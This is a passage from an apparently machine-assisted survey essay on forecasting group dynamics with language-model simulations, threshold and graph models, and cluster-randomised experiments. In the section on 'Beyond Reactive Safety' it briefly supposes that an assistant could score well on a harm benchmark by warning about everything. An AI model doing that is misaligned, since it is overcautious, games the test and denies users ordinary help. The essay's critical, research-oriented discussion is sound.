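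The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means that guessing equal shares for every answer would have been more accurate. All of these models are now old. Larger models did better, but each further gain required multiplying the model's size, and letting models reason for longer did not help. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided, as they probably are about who was right in a quarrel.

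### Effects of an experiment

For planning, predicting effects matters more than predicting levels (see the previous section). For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative US samples, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the material. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so memory of published results cannot explain the success.

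This is the best evidence in favour of simulated people, and it concerns the right quantity. But GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large, and correlation does not measure that error. The correlation would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the true one. If an assistant suggests a talk because it expects a relationship to improve by 8 points and something else to worsen by 6, it chooses wrongly if the true improvement is 4. Accuracy was also lower in nine megastudies, which compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome. Choosing among eight sensible drafts of a message is more like a megastudy than a single experiment with two very different texts.

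A later replication had more mixed results. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou reran more than 150 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Where the original studies had found no effect, it produced a significant one in about 72 per cent of cases. A developer using a simulator with this tendency would often wrongly conclude that two equally good replies differ in quality.

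Most of these experiments show people one text and question them immediately afterwards, so they can test a prediction that flattery makes someone less willing to apologise that day, but not a prediction about the two colleagues in June.

### Change over several years

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast changes in values with the World Values Survey, which asks similar questions in many countries every few years. The researchers divided respondents into 28 Chinese and 23 US groups by sex, age, education and income. Five open language models learned how each group's most common answers had changed between the rounds of about 2006 and 2011, then predicted its most common answers in the 2017 or 2018 round. The researchers compared these predictions with the groups' actual most common answers.

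The models received a group's previous answer and, in the full version, a language model's estimate of how three relevant news events might have affected it. On questions that also appeared in training, Qwen3-14B scored 52.3 out of 100 for US groups without this information, 67.6 with training on past answers, and 77.7 with events as well. The corresponding scores for Chinese groups were 59.8, 71.2 and 81.8.

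These gains do not show that the models can forecast change, because the study lacks the most obvious comparison, a forecast that every group will repeat its last answer. If 85 per cent of the most common answers stayed the same, that forecast would beat every score above. The later survey round also predates the language models by years, so their training data may include its results.

Some apparent changes may not be real either. The US group with the largest shift was young women with medium education and high incomes, and the survey included seven of them in 2011 and 18 in 2017. If 60 per cent of all such women agree with a statement, most of a random sample of seven will disagree with it 29 per cent of the time. Recording only each group's most common answer also distorts the size of changes, because a fall in agreement from 90 to 55 per cent counts as no change and a fall from 51 to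 49 per cent counts as a change of mind.

### Change over days and months

SocioVerse2 contains seven case studies, several with real time series. One simulates the attitudes of 1,000 Twitter users for a week after a triggering event in each of three US movements: MeToo, the dispute over *Roe v. Wade*, and Black Lives Matter. A language model plays the 300 most influential users, and a formula for how opinions spread governs the other 700. The study compares the simulation with the average attitude in the same users' real tweets at 12-hour intervals.

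The best combinations of language model and formula correlated with the real series at 0.72 for MeToo, 0.76 for *Roe* and 0.61 for Black Lives Matter. The best formulas without a language model reached 0.48, 0.73 and 0.45. However, no single formula was best for all three movements. The formula that worked best with the language model for MeToo reached only 0.43 for *Roe*, well below the 0.73 of the best formula alone. Someone simulating a new movement would have to choose a formula before knowing which one fits. The researchers also fed real news into the simulation as it ran, such as a report of arrests at protests, which gave it some information that a true forecast would not have.

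High accuracy for individual users also needs careful interpretation. For MeToo, the simulated users took the same stance as their real counterparts 96.8 per cent of the time, but their F1 score, the measure used in the births competition, was only 0.34. If that score is an unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three possible stances, always guessing the most common stance would give about 0.33.

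Two other cases predict monthly economic indices. For the US manufacturing index, 300 simulated firms answer the questions that real purchasing managers receive. Over the 32 months after the language model's training data ended, the average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would not change. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 17 of 29 months (58.6 per cent), and the market consensus did so in 15 (51.7 per cent). Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the simulated survey process, but a difference of two months is too small to support that.

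The results for consumer confidence are better. From January 2020 to March 2026, a simulated population of 250,000 US households tracked the official index more closely than twelve statistical methods, especially around shocks such as the start of the pandemic. However, the method blends its forecast with the previous month's official figure, and the whole period falls before the stated end of the language model's training data. The results after that date are encouraging but cover only three monthly observations. The average error was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best rival method.

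### A month on a simulated forum

A simulation can produce an accurate index even if the simulated people never interact. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) tested interaction directly in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated 30 days of the technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, repeated the simulation 30 times, and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum.

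Each agent had an age, education level, political leaning, interests and a tendency towards more or less toxic behaviour. At each turn, an active agent could do nothing or take one of two randomly drawn actions, such as commenting or sharing a link. The researchers used a language model without the usual safety training because ordinary assistants are too polite to imitate forum users.

| Over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
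|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of new threads started by the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Size of the densely connected core, as a share of the largest connected network | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Connections with repeated exchanges | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |

The simulation matched Voat in its numbers of users and threads, but this is weak evidence that it is realistic, because the researchers had used Voat data to set the rates at which agents arrived, left and posted. The topics also matched, partly because the agents shared links taken from Voat. Who talked to whom matched much less well. Voat had a few dominant users and more pairs who interacted repeatedly, while the simulated conversations were spread more evenly. The opening posts of simulated threads were also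 far more hostile than Voat's, but the replies were less toxic.

Tomašević and colleagues attribute much of this to the agents' lack of memory. When an agent replied, it was given at most three earlier items in the thread and no record of past encounters with the other user, so it could not hold a grudge. A simulation of this kind might help predict how many people would post under a new ranking rule, but it could hardly predict which of them would quarrel.

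The study is unusually careful, since it repeats the simulation and reports where it fails, but it did not compare the effects of simulated policies with those of real ones. Even if the simulated forum matched Voat better on every row of the table, it might not react to a new rule as Voat would have. In a shorter test, giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 per cent, whereas removing only their political leanings changed little. Since rewriting profiles can have such a large effect, a developer comparing two runs needs to know which differences come from the policy.

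### When the wording changes the result

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured this sensitivity in two simulations. In the first, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described the same strategic character in prose, a descriptive list or a table, intending all three to mean the same. They also varied how they presented the game and the record of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference each choice made to the rate of cooperation, in percentage points.

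| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Presentation of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

All the differences in the first row are statistically significant, but several of the smaller ones are not. With GPT-5.2, the agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the description was plain prose and 23.0 per cent when it was a descriptive list. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the society was cooperative, depending on which version they used.

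Interaction accounts for much of the gap. Changing the format altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average when it played against fixed strategies, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. One early defection can provoke another, so small differences grow, as they do in the second section's bound when L is above 1. Interaction also increased the difference for Claude and Gemini, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek.

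The second simulation placed 100 agents with fixed opinions on a social network for 15 rounds. With GPT-5.2, describing the agents in prose instead of bullet points left the type of action (post, repost, reply or silence) unchanged 99.7 per cent of the time, but the agents chose the same person to respond to only 55.1 per cent of the time. Agents described in prose responded more often to people with other opinions, and their network ended less divided, scoring 0.19 lower on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly like-minded agents stick together. For Claude and DeepSeek, the final change in this measure was not significant. Changing how often agents were active altered the network with all four models, but changing the number of recommended posts had little effect.

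Checking only what individual agents do would have missed most of this change, because it was in the ties between them. In a simulation of a work team, a formatting choice could similarly decide whether the sender turns to the colleague or to somebody else.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, argued that a claim should be no stronger than its supporting checks justify, and that policy advice needs the strictest checks. It reported that the same change produced a 76-point shift in one model and a 1-point shift in another. Because the paper belongs to the same programme of work, it does not independently confirm the later results.

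These audits measured the level of cooperation or division, not the effect of a policy. A new format would preserve the difference between two versions of a simulation only if it changed cooperation equally in both. That isn't always possible, since a policy that raises cooperation by 10 points can't do so when 98 per cent of moves are already cooperative. A developer would have to compare the policies under several formats and models to see whether the same one performs best each time.

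### How critics and proponents read the evidence

In a 2026 critical review of the field, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg made the best-known case against relying on such simulations. They argue that language models make agents behave more realistically than hand-written rules did, but bring new problems, including hidden workings, cultural bias and sensitivity to prompts. According to Tomašević and colleagues, reviews of the field find that most studies rely on someone's judgement that the behaviour looks believable, and that nearly all report a single run. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that the simulations can be circular. A model trained on hostile online arguments may produce them whatever the platform's design, so hostility in the simulation does not show that the design caused it.

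Proponents reply that the problems can be solved and simulations are already useful for trying out ideas before a study with people. Their best evidence is the work on 1,000 interviewed people and on experimental effects. Park has since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. Simile's accuracy figures for its products are self-reported. The 0.85 from the academic study is not evidence for them, because it applies to the particular interviews, questions and models used in that study.

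The favourable evidence comes from simulated people who answered alone, both in Park's study and in the experiments. The critics' objections apply most to agents that influence one another over many steps, and the Voat comparison and the audits support the objections in that case. A developer could reasonably use simulated people to discard bad survey questions or weak drafts, while treating a year-long simulation of a team as a source of hypotheses.

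### Training an assistant on simulated consequences

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Chenkai Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that simulates how a piece of advice could spread through society over time and uses the projection to make an assistant's replies safer. For example, a manager might ask for a template to record colleagues' mistakes. This seems harmless for one team, but if thousands of teams adopted it, people might stop admitting mistakes.

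To test the system, Sun and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which a harmless-looking request leads indirectly to harm. They report an improvement of more than 20 per cent on these scenarios and an average win rate above 70 per cent against strong alternatives on existing safety tests. They describe the system as a proof of concept.

Success on the 100 scenarios shows that an assistant can learn to mention indirect harms more often, which is useful but falls short of foresight. Somebody had already thought of these harms, so a language model may recognise them from similar stories in its training data. An assistant could also do well by warning about everything, because every scenario ends in harm. Adding 100 similar requests that turn out well would show whether it was doing this.

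Above all, the scenarios have no observed outcomes, whereas the shopping study had real purchases. To test how well the assistant predicts the template's effects, researchers would have to record its predictions in advance, follow teams that adopted the template and teams that did not, and count how often people in each group still admitted their mistakes some months later.

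## What a model of group dynamics would have to contain

Suppose a developer has an accurate user model for each of the five people in the team. Running the five models separately would still not predict what happens to the team, because each model treats the other four people's behaviour as fixed, when they are also reacting.

### Why separate user models do not add up

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window,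 but nobody would join in, and the riot would end with one participant.

The average threshold has gone from 49.50 to 49.51. A set of user models that missed this one threshold by 1 and got the other 99 right would have an average error of 0.01, but would be wrong about what 99 people do. Inferring people's dispositions from what the crowd does is just as unsafe. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

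If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. Knowing F requires everyone's thresholds together, since a single gap can stop the process.

The same thing can happen in a small team. Suppose each of five members will start settling disagreements by carefully drafted messages once a certain number of colleagues already do, and these thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts and the team keeps talking. If an assistant persuades one of the members with a threshold of 1 to start anyway, the other four follow one after another. A user model of the first member would correctly predict a small change in that person's habits, but it would miss the change in the other four.

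People are less mechanical than this, and one might expect their unpredictability to make groups even harder to forecast. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that it depends on the size of the group. They replaced the strict rule with a probability of taking part,

p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L the present level of participation, both in per cent. With m = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the present level joins with a probability of 12 per cent. The simulated groups had normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, values at which small differences between groups matter most.

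With strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups of 100 ended with nearly everyone taking part, and participation stayed low in the rest. With the probabilistic rule, all of them reached full participation within 25 steps, because somebody eventually joined by chance where the strict rule would have stopped the spread. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten steps. But groups of ten were still unpredictable after 100 steps, when their participation varied with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 under the strict rule. A work team may therefore be harder to predict than a crowd, even though it has far fewer people to model.

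Experiments with people have found tipping points similar to those in these simulations. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, players were paired, saw a picture of a face and proposed a name for it, earning money if their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates joined and persistently used a different one. When confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, the others switched. Smaller minorities failed, though one of them was only a single person short.

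The players were strangers with no reason to prefer one name to another, and the researchers expect the critical share to vary between settings. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed participants' preferences so that the old norm became costly to keep, while still penalising anyone who deviated from what others did. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon a norm that had become harmful. However, the researchers knew the quantities that determine the thresholds because they had set the payoffs, whereas in an office someone would have to estimate those quantities.

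An assistant could create a persistent minority. If it drafts messages for 30 people in a company of 100 and always recommends putting complaints in writing, it acts rather like the confederates. No one has tested whether this is enough to change a real company's habits.

### Ties, reputations and norms

How large would the state of a five-person team be? Suppose each member can be in ten states, which combine mood, workload and beliefs, and each of the 20 directed ties has three levels of trust. The number of possible team states is

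10⁵ × 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁴.

If a developer observed a million such teams every week for a year, it would have one observation for every 6.7 million states. Treating the members as interchangeable reduces the number of states by a factor of at most 120, which still leaves more than 55,000 states per observation.

This count also leaves out reputations and norms. A reputation depends on what people have seen or heard, so the model has to record which of the other three know about the quarrel and whose version they heard. A norm, such as "we talk before we write", is an expectation that members share, and it can outlast the people who started it. Zhang and colleagues write in their position paper on physical and social prediction that research on social world models still pays too little attention to lasting norms, culture and power structures.

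A model can't learn a separate prediction for each of these states, so it has to apply the same rules to many people and ties. A graph world model does this by representing the state as a network, in which each node has a list of numbers that describe it and the edges record which nodes are connected. To predict the next step, the model updates each node's numbers by combining them with messages from its neighbours, using a rule that all nodes share. The number of parameters therefore doesn't grow with the number of people, and what the model learns about one pair applies to others.

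Errors also travel along the edges. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound of the same form as the Lipschitz bound in the second section, but with the growth factor split in two:

L = ρ(A) × w.

Here w measures how strongly the learned rule amplifies its inputs, and ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network's shape spreads them. For a team of five, ρ(A) is 1.7 if people talk only to their neighbours in a chain, 2 if everyone talks only to the manager, and 4 if everyone talks to everyone. With w = 0.3 and a one-step error of 0.01, the bound on the error after 20 steps is 0.02 for the chain, 0.025 for the team with a manager and 1.87 for the fully connected team. A learned rule that is safe to use in one team could therefore be useless in another.

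The experiments support this only in part. Song and Cai simulated networks of 50 nodes in seven shapes. The fully connected network had the highest spectral radius, 49, but the lowest typical error after 32 steps. Predictions diverged in all three runs on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have most of the ties, although their spectral radius was only about 6. The error's growth rate rose with the predicted factor, but the typical error was practically flat or falling for all seven shapes. One likely reason is that the paper's basic model scales down messages between well-connected nodes, which limits the shape's contribution to 1 for any connected network. If so, the bound greatly overstates the danger in dense groups.

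The finding about changing ties matters more for relationships. If the model predicts the ties as well, an error about a person causes errors about their ties, and the reverse. Let e be the error in the nodes and f the error in the edges. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L_X eₖ + L_A fₖ + ε and fₖ₊₁ ≤ M_X eₖ + M_A fₖ + ε,

where ε is the new error at each step, assumed equal for both. Suppose each kind of error shrinks to 0.9 of its size when left to itself, and each also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. The combined growth factor is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Errors that would fade separately now grow, as in the second section's example when L rises from 0.9 to 1.1. If the model slightly overestimates how angry the sender is, it predicts that the sender avoids the colleague, and from the avoidance it predicts more anger.

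After 32 steps in simulations with changing edges, models trained on such changes had about one-eleventh the error of models trained with fixed edges. They had lower error in all 36 comparisons. This large effect is unsurprising, since the fixed-edge models' training included no edge changes. Song and Cai also report that the combined growth factor exceeded both separate factors in all 108 trained models, but this follows from the algebra whenever each kind of error affects the other, so it isn't independent support for the theory.

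All of these networks are artificial, and their nodes represent software agents, tools and the like rather than people. The list of nodes is also fixed, so the model can't represent someone leaving the team unless the developers add a way to do so, such as marking a node as inactive. Such a departure may be the most important consequence of a quarrel.

### What a mean-field approximation saves and loses

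A company of 1,000 people has 999,000 directed ties, far too many for anyone to measure well. A mean-field approximation ignores them and lets each person respond to the group's average. If μ(x) is the share of people in state x, the shares at the next step are

μ′(x′) = Σ μ(x) P(x′ | x, a, μ), summed over all states x,

where a is the system's action. With ten states per person, the model has to track ten shares, whether the company has 100 employees or 100,000. Without the approximation, 1,000 people have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of states even before counting ties. Granovetter's formula is itself a mean-field model, because everyone in the square reacts to the same total.

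Replacing individual neighbours' actions with their average is just as useful for learning which actions work. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yaodong Yang and colleagues had each agent learn the value of its own action combined with the average action of its neighbours. If 20 neighbours each choose between two actions, there are 1,048,576 combinations but only 21 possible averages.

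The approximation works best in large groups, where random variation between individuals largely cancels out. If each member independently has a 50% chance of being in a good mood, the share in a good mood has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points in a company of 1,000, but 22 points in a team of five. The average is therefore a poor summary of the team even when its members don't influence one another.

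A mean-field model also discards who influences whom. Suppose people adopt a habit once at least half of those they listen to have it, and one member in each of two five-person teams starts writing formal complaints. In the first team, the other four listen only to that member, so all four follow. In the second team, everybody listens to everybody, so that member is only one of the four people each colleague listens to, and nobody follows. The mean-field model has the same input for both teams, one member in five writing complaints, so it has to predict the same future for both.

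Granovetter, quoted by Macy and Evtushenko, argues that the network may make little difference if a group's equilibrium is very stable, but can matter more than individual preferences if the equilibrium is unstable. A mean-field model could therefore be adequate for forecasting how many employees will use an assistant in a settled company, but fail in a new team or during a reorganisation. A compromise is to keep separate averages for types of people, such as managers and new employees, together with the influence of each type on itself and the others. Three types would require nine influences instead of 999,000, but the model would still miss the influence of one new employee everyone listens to.

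### Members who adapt

Even a model that contained every tie could fail if it assumed that people's habits stay the same. When an assistant changes what members can see of one another, they may treat one another differently, and their past behaviour is then a poor guide to what they will do next. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of such adaptation against real groups.

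In the study, 120 people played Clean Up, a video game for groups of five. Players earn a point for every apple they pick in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, slowing the apples' growth and eventually stopping it. Anyone can clean the river but has to leave the orchard to do it, so each player is tempted to let the others clean. In the identifiable condition, every player had their own colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. An earlier version of the study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), adds that players could punish one another with fines. A player who imposed a fine lost 4 points, and the player fined lost 40.

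The model consists of reinforcement-learning agents that play the same game. Each learns separately, by trial and error, in a world where the others are learning too (a version of the multi-agent process described in the section on conversation partners). Besides the points for apples, an agent has a motive to protect its reputation:

rᵢ = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the agent's own contribution and c̄ the group's average. α lies between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With middle values, an agent that cleans 4 units less than average loses 10.8 points, while one that cleans 4 units more loses only 0.72. Agents therefore dislike looking lazy much more than they dislike being exploited.

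Both people and agents cleaned significantly more, and earned more as a group, when players were identifiable. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and the groups that took turns more consistently did better.

The effect of anonymity is weaker support for the model than it looks. The agents' motive depends on seeing what the others contribute, and the researchers scrambled that information in the anonymous condition, so some loss of cooperation was almost built in. Turn-taking is better evidence because nobody programmed it. Hughes and colleagues also point out that agents in several earlier models care about how evenly apples are shared, and so should not respond to anonymity. Still, they don't claim that reputation is the only explanation. The agreement is in the direction of the effects rather than their size, and the agents are told that cleaning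 counts as contributing, whereas a real team has to work out what counts and may disagree about it.

The agents are useful for planning because they can respond to a changed situation by learning again. A model that only imitated players from identifiable groups would predict the same amount of cleaning after the names had disappeared. Something similar could happen in an office if an assistant writes everyone's messages. A thoughtful apology would no longer show that the sender made an effort, and people might stop giving one another credit for it. This is a guess, which researchers could test by telling some teams which messages the assistant wrote. The Clean Up experiment lasted about an hour, so it provides little evidence about reputations that people build over months.

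### Experiments on whole groups

To learn how groups respond, a model needs data from interventions on groups. Trials that compare individuals, like the feed experiments described earlier, miss interference, where treating one person changes another's outcome. With interference, each person's outcome in a team of five can depend on which of the five are treated, so each person has 32 possible outcomes instead of two.

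Ignoring interference can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose employees work in teams of five, and a flattering assistant raises its user's satisfaction with work by 2 points, but the messages it encourages lower each teammate's satisfaction by 1 point. In a trial, the developer gives it to a random half of employees. Users and non-users have on average the same number of teammates with the assistant, so both groups lose equally from other people's messages, and the measured effect is a gain of 2 points. If everyone gets the assistant, each person gains 2 points from using it and loses 4 from their teammates' messages, for a net loss of 2 points.

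In a cluster-randomised experiment, researchers assign whole teams to one version or the other, so that the comparison includes what members do to one another. The price is statistical power. Members of the same team resemble each other, and a fifth answer from a team adds less information than a first answer from a new one. If m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between members' outcomes (here not the spectral radius), the required number of people is multiplied by

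1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The table shows what this means for detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The correlations are assumed.

| Unit of assignment | Correlation | Multiplier | People per version | Units per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | – | 1 | 393 | 393 |
| Team of 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 865 | 173 |
| Department of 50 | 0.1 | 5.9 | about 2,300 | 47 |
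| Community of 1,000 | 0.05 | 51 | about 20,000 | 21 |

If the outcome is a property of the team, such as whether it has split into camps, each team provides one observation. The experiment then needs 393 teams, or almost 2,000 people, per version.

Clusters also have to be separate from each other, and on a social platform they rarely are. Johan Ugander, Brian Karrer and colleagues (2013) proposed a partial solution in *Graph Cluster Randomization*. The platform divides its network into densely connected clusters, randomly assigns each cluster the old or new version, and gives most weight to people whose contacts got the same version as they did. If the platform flipped a coin for each user instead, someone with 20 contacts would have about a one in two million chance of getting the new version along with all of them. With cluster assignment, the chance is one in eight if the user and contacts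 fall into three clusters. Ties between clusters still cause some bias, which larger clusters reduce, but larger clusters also leave fewer units to compare.

The best example of what such experiments can show comes from schools. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow (2016) mapped the social networks of 56 schools with 24,191 students. In randomly chosen schools, they invited a random group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict. Over the following year, those schools recorded 30 per cent fewer disciplinary reports of student conflict than the comparison schools. The effect was stronger where the group happened to include more students whom others paid attention to. The experiment therefore measured a group outcome over a year and showed that a programme's effect depends on which members it reaches, which a mean-field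 model would leave out. Disciplinary reports depend on what teachers notice, and students in a school are not colleagues, but none of the trials described above is a comparable experiment on an AI assistant.

To detect tipping points, researchers would also have to vary the share of people who have the assistant from group to group, for instance 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent. If a norm changes only once a quarter of a group has switched, a trial that gives the assistant to a tenth of each company may find no effect, even though a launch to everybody may still change the norm. Testing five shares would divide an already small number of groups into five sets.

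Records of ordinary work are much easier to obtain. Stanford's *How AI could uncover the hidden ways people work together* (2026) describes a "large coordination model" planned by Yankai Wang and Amir Goldberg. It would use the architecture of language models to predict the next event in an organisation instead of the next word, learning from anonymised calendars, emails and shared documents. Wang and Goldberg hope to anticipate bottlenecks and to test changes to a company's structure on a virtual copy, but they have no findings yet. Predicting bottlenecks from such records seems feasible. Testing a reorganisation is harder because managers often reorganise teams that are already in trouble. As with the loneliness log in the third section, it is then hard to separate the effects of the action from those of the problem that prompted it.

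Felicis, an investor in the start-up Humans&, wrote in January 2026 that the company was rebuilding models around long-term reinforcement learning because the success of human groups depends on consequences that unfold over time. Liberal.gr's *Humans&* reports initial funding of $480 million and quotes the chief executive, Eric Zelikman, on its plan for a model that understands people's motives and relationships. Both pages describe the company's aims but give no results. Success would also be hard to measure, since Microsoft notes that the field lacks benchmarks for how well AI agents work with groups of people.

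### Whose outcomes count

Even a perfect group model would only predict the result of each action, and someone would still have to decide which result is better. For example, the model might forecast how the five members would rate their working life after three months, from 0 to 10, under each of two options. The assistant could advise the sender to move discussions to a channel without the colleague, or to hold a conversation with everyone present.

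| | Separate channel | Joint conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 8 | 6 |
| Three other members, each | 8 | 6 |
| Colleague | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 33 | 29 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 |

An assistant that maximises the sum of the ratings, or counts only its user's rating, chooses the separate channel. One that protects the worst-off member chooses the joint conversation. An assistant could also maximise the sum plus λ times the lowest rating, and would then choose the joint conversation if λ is greater than 1. Or it could apply a floor, maximising the sum only among actions that leave nobody below 4.

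Judging plans only by their lowest rating would mean rejecting one that gives four people a 9 and the colleague a 4.9, because of a tenth of a point. It also lets whoever gives the lowest ratings decide for the team, which rewards exaggeration. Adding up the ratings makes the result less sensitive to one person, but it allows four people to gain by excluding the fifth. All of these rules treat a 5 as meaning the same from everyone, and none counts group outcomes that members don't notice, such as problems nobody raises any more.

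It is unclear who should choose between the rules. Goldberg, in work with Phanish Puranam that Stanford summarises, argues that AI can take over much of a manager's predicting, but that people still have to decide which goals are worth pursuing, since designers set a machine's priorities. That seems right for now, but "people" could mean the employer who pays for the assistant, the manager, the sender, or all five members. An employer might prioritise output, while the sender might prioritise winning the quarrel. The colleague may have no say, although the model needs information about them to represent their ties.

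The strongest case is for letting the whole team choose a floor before any quarrel begins, when nobody knows who will be left out. That would not settle the matter permanently, because the assistant's advice may change what members want. The third section's question about which preferences should count would then apply to all five members.
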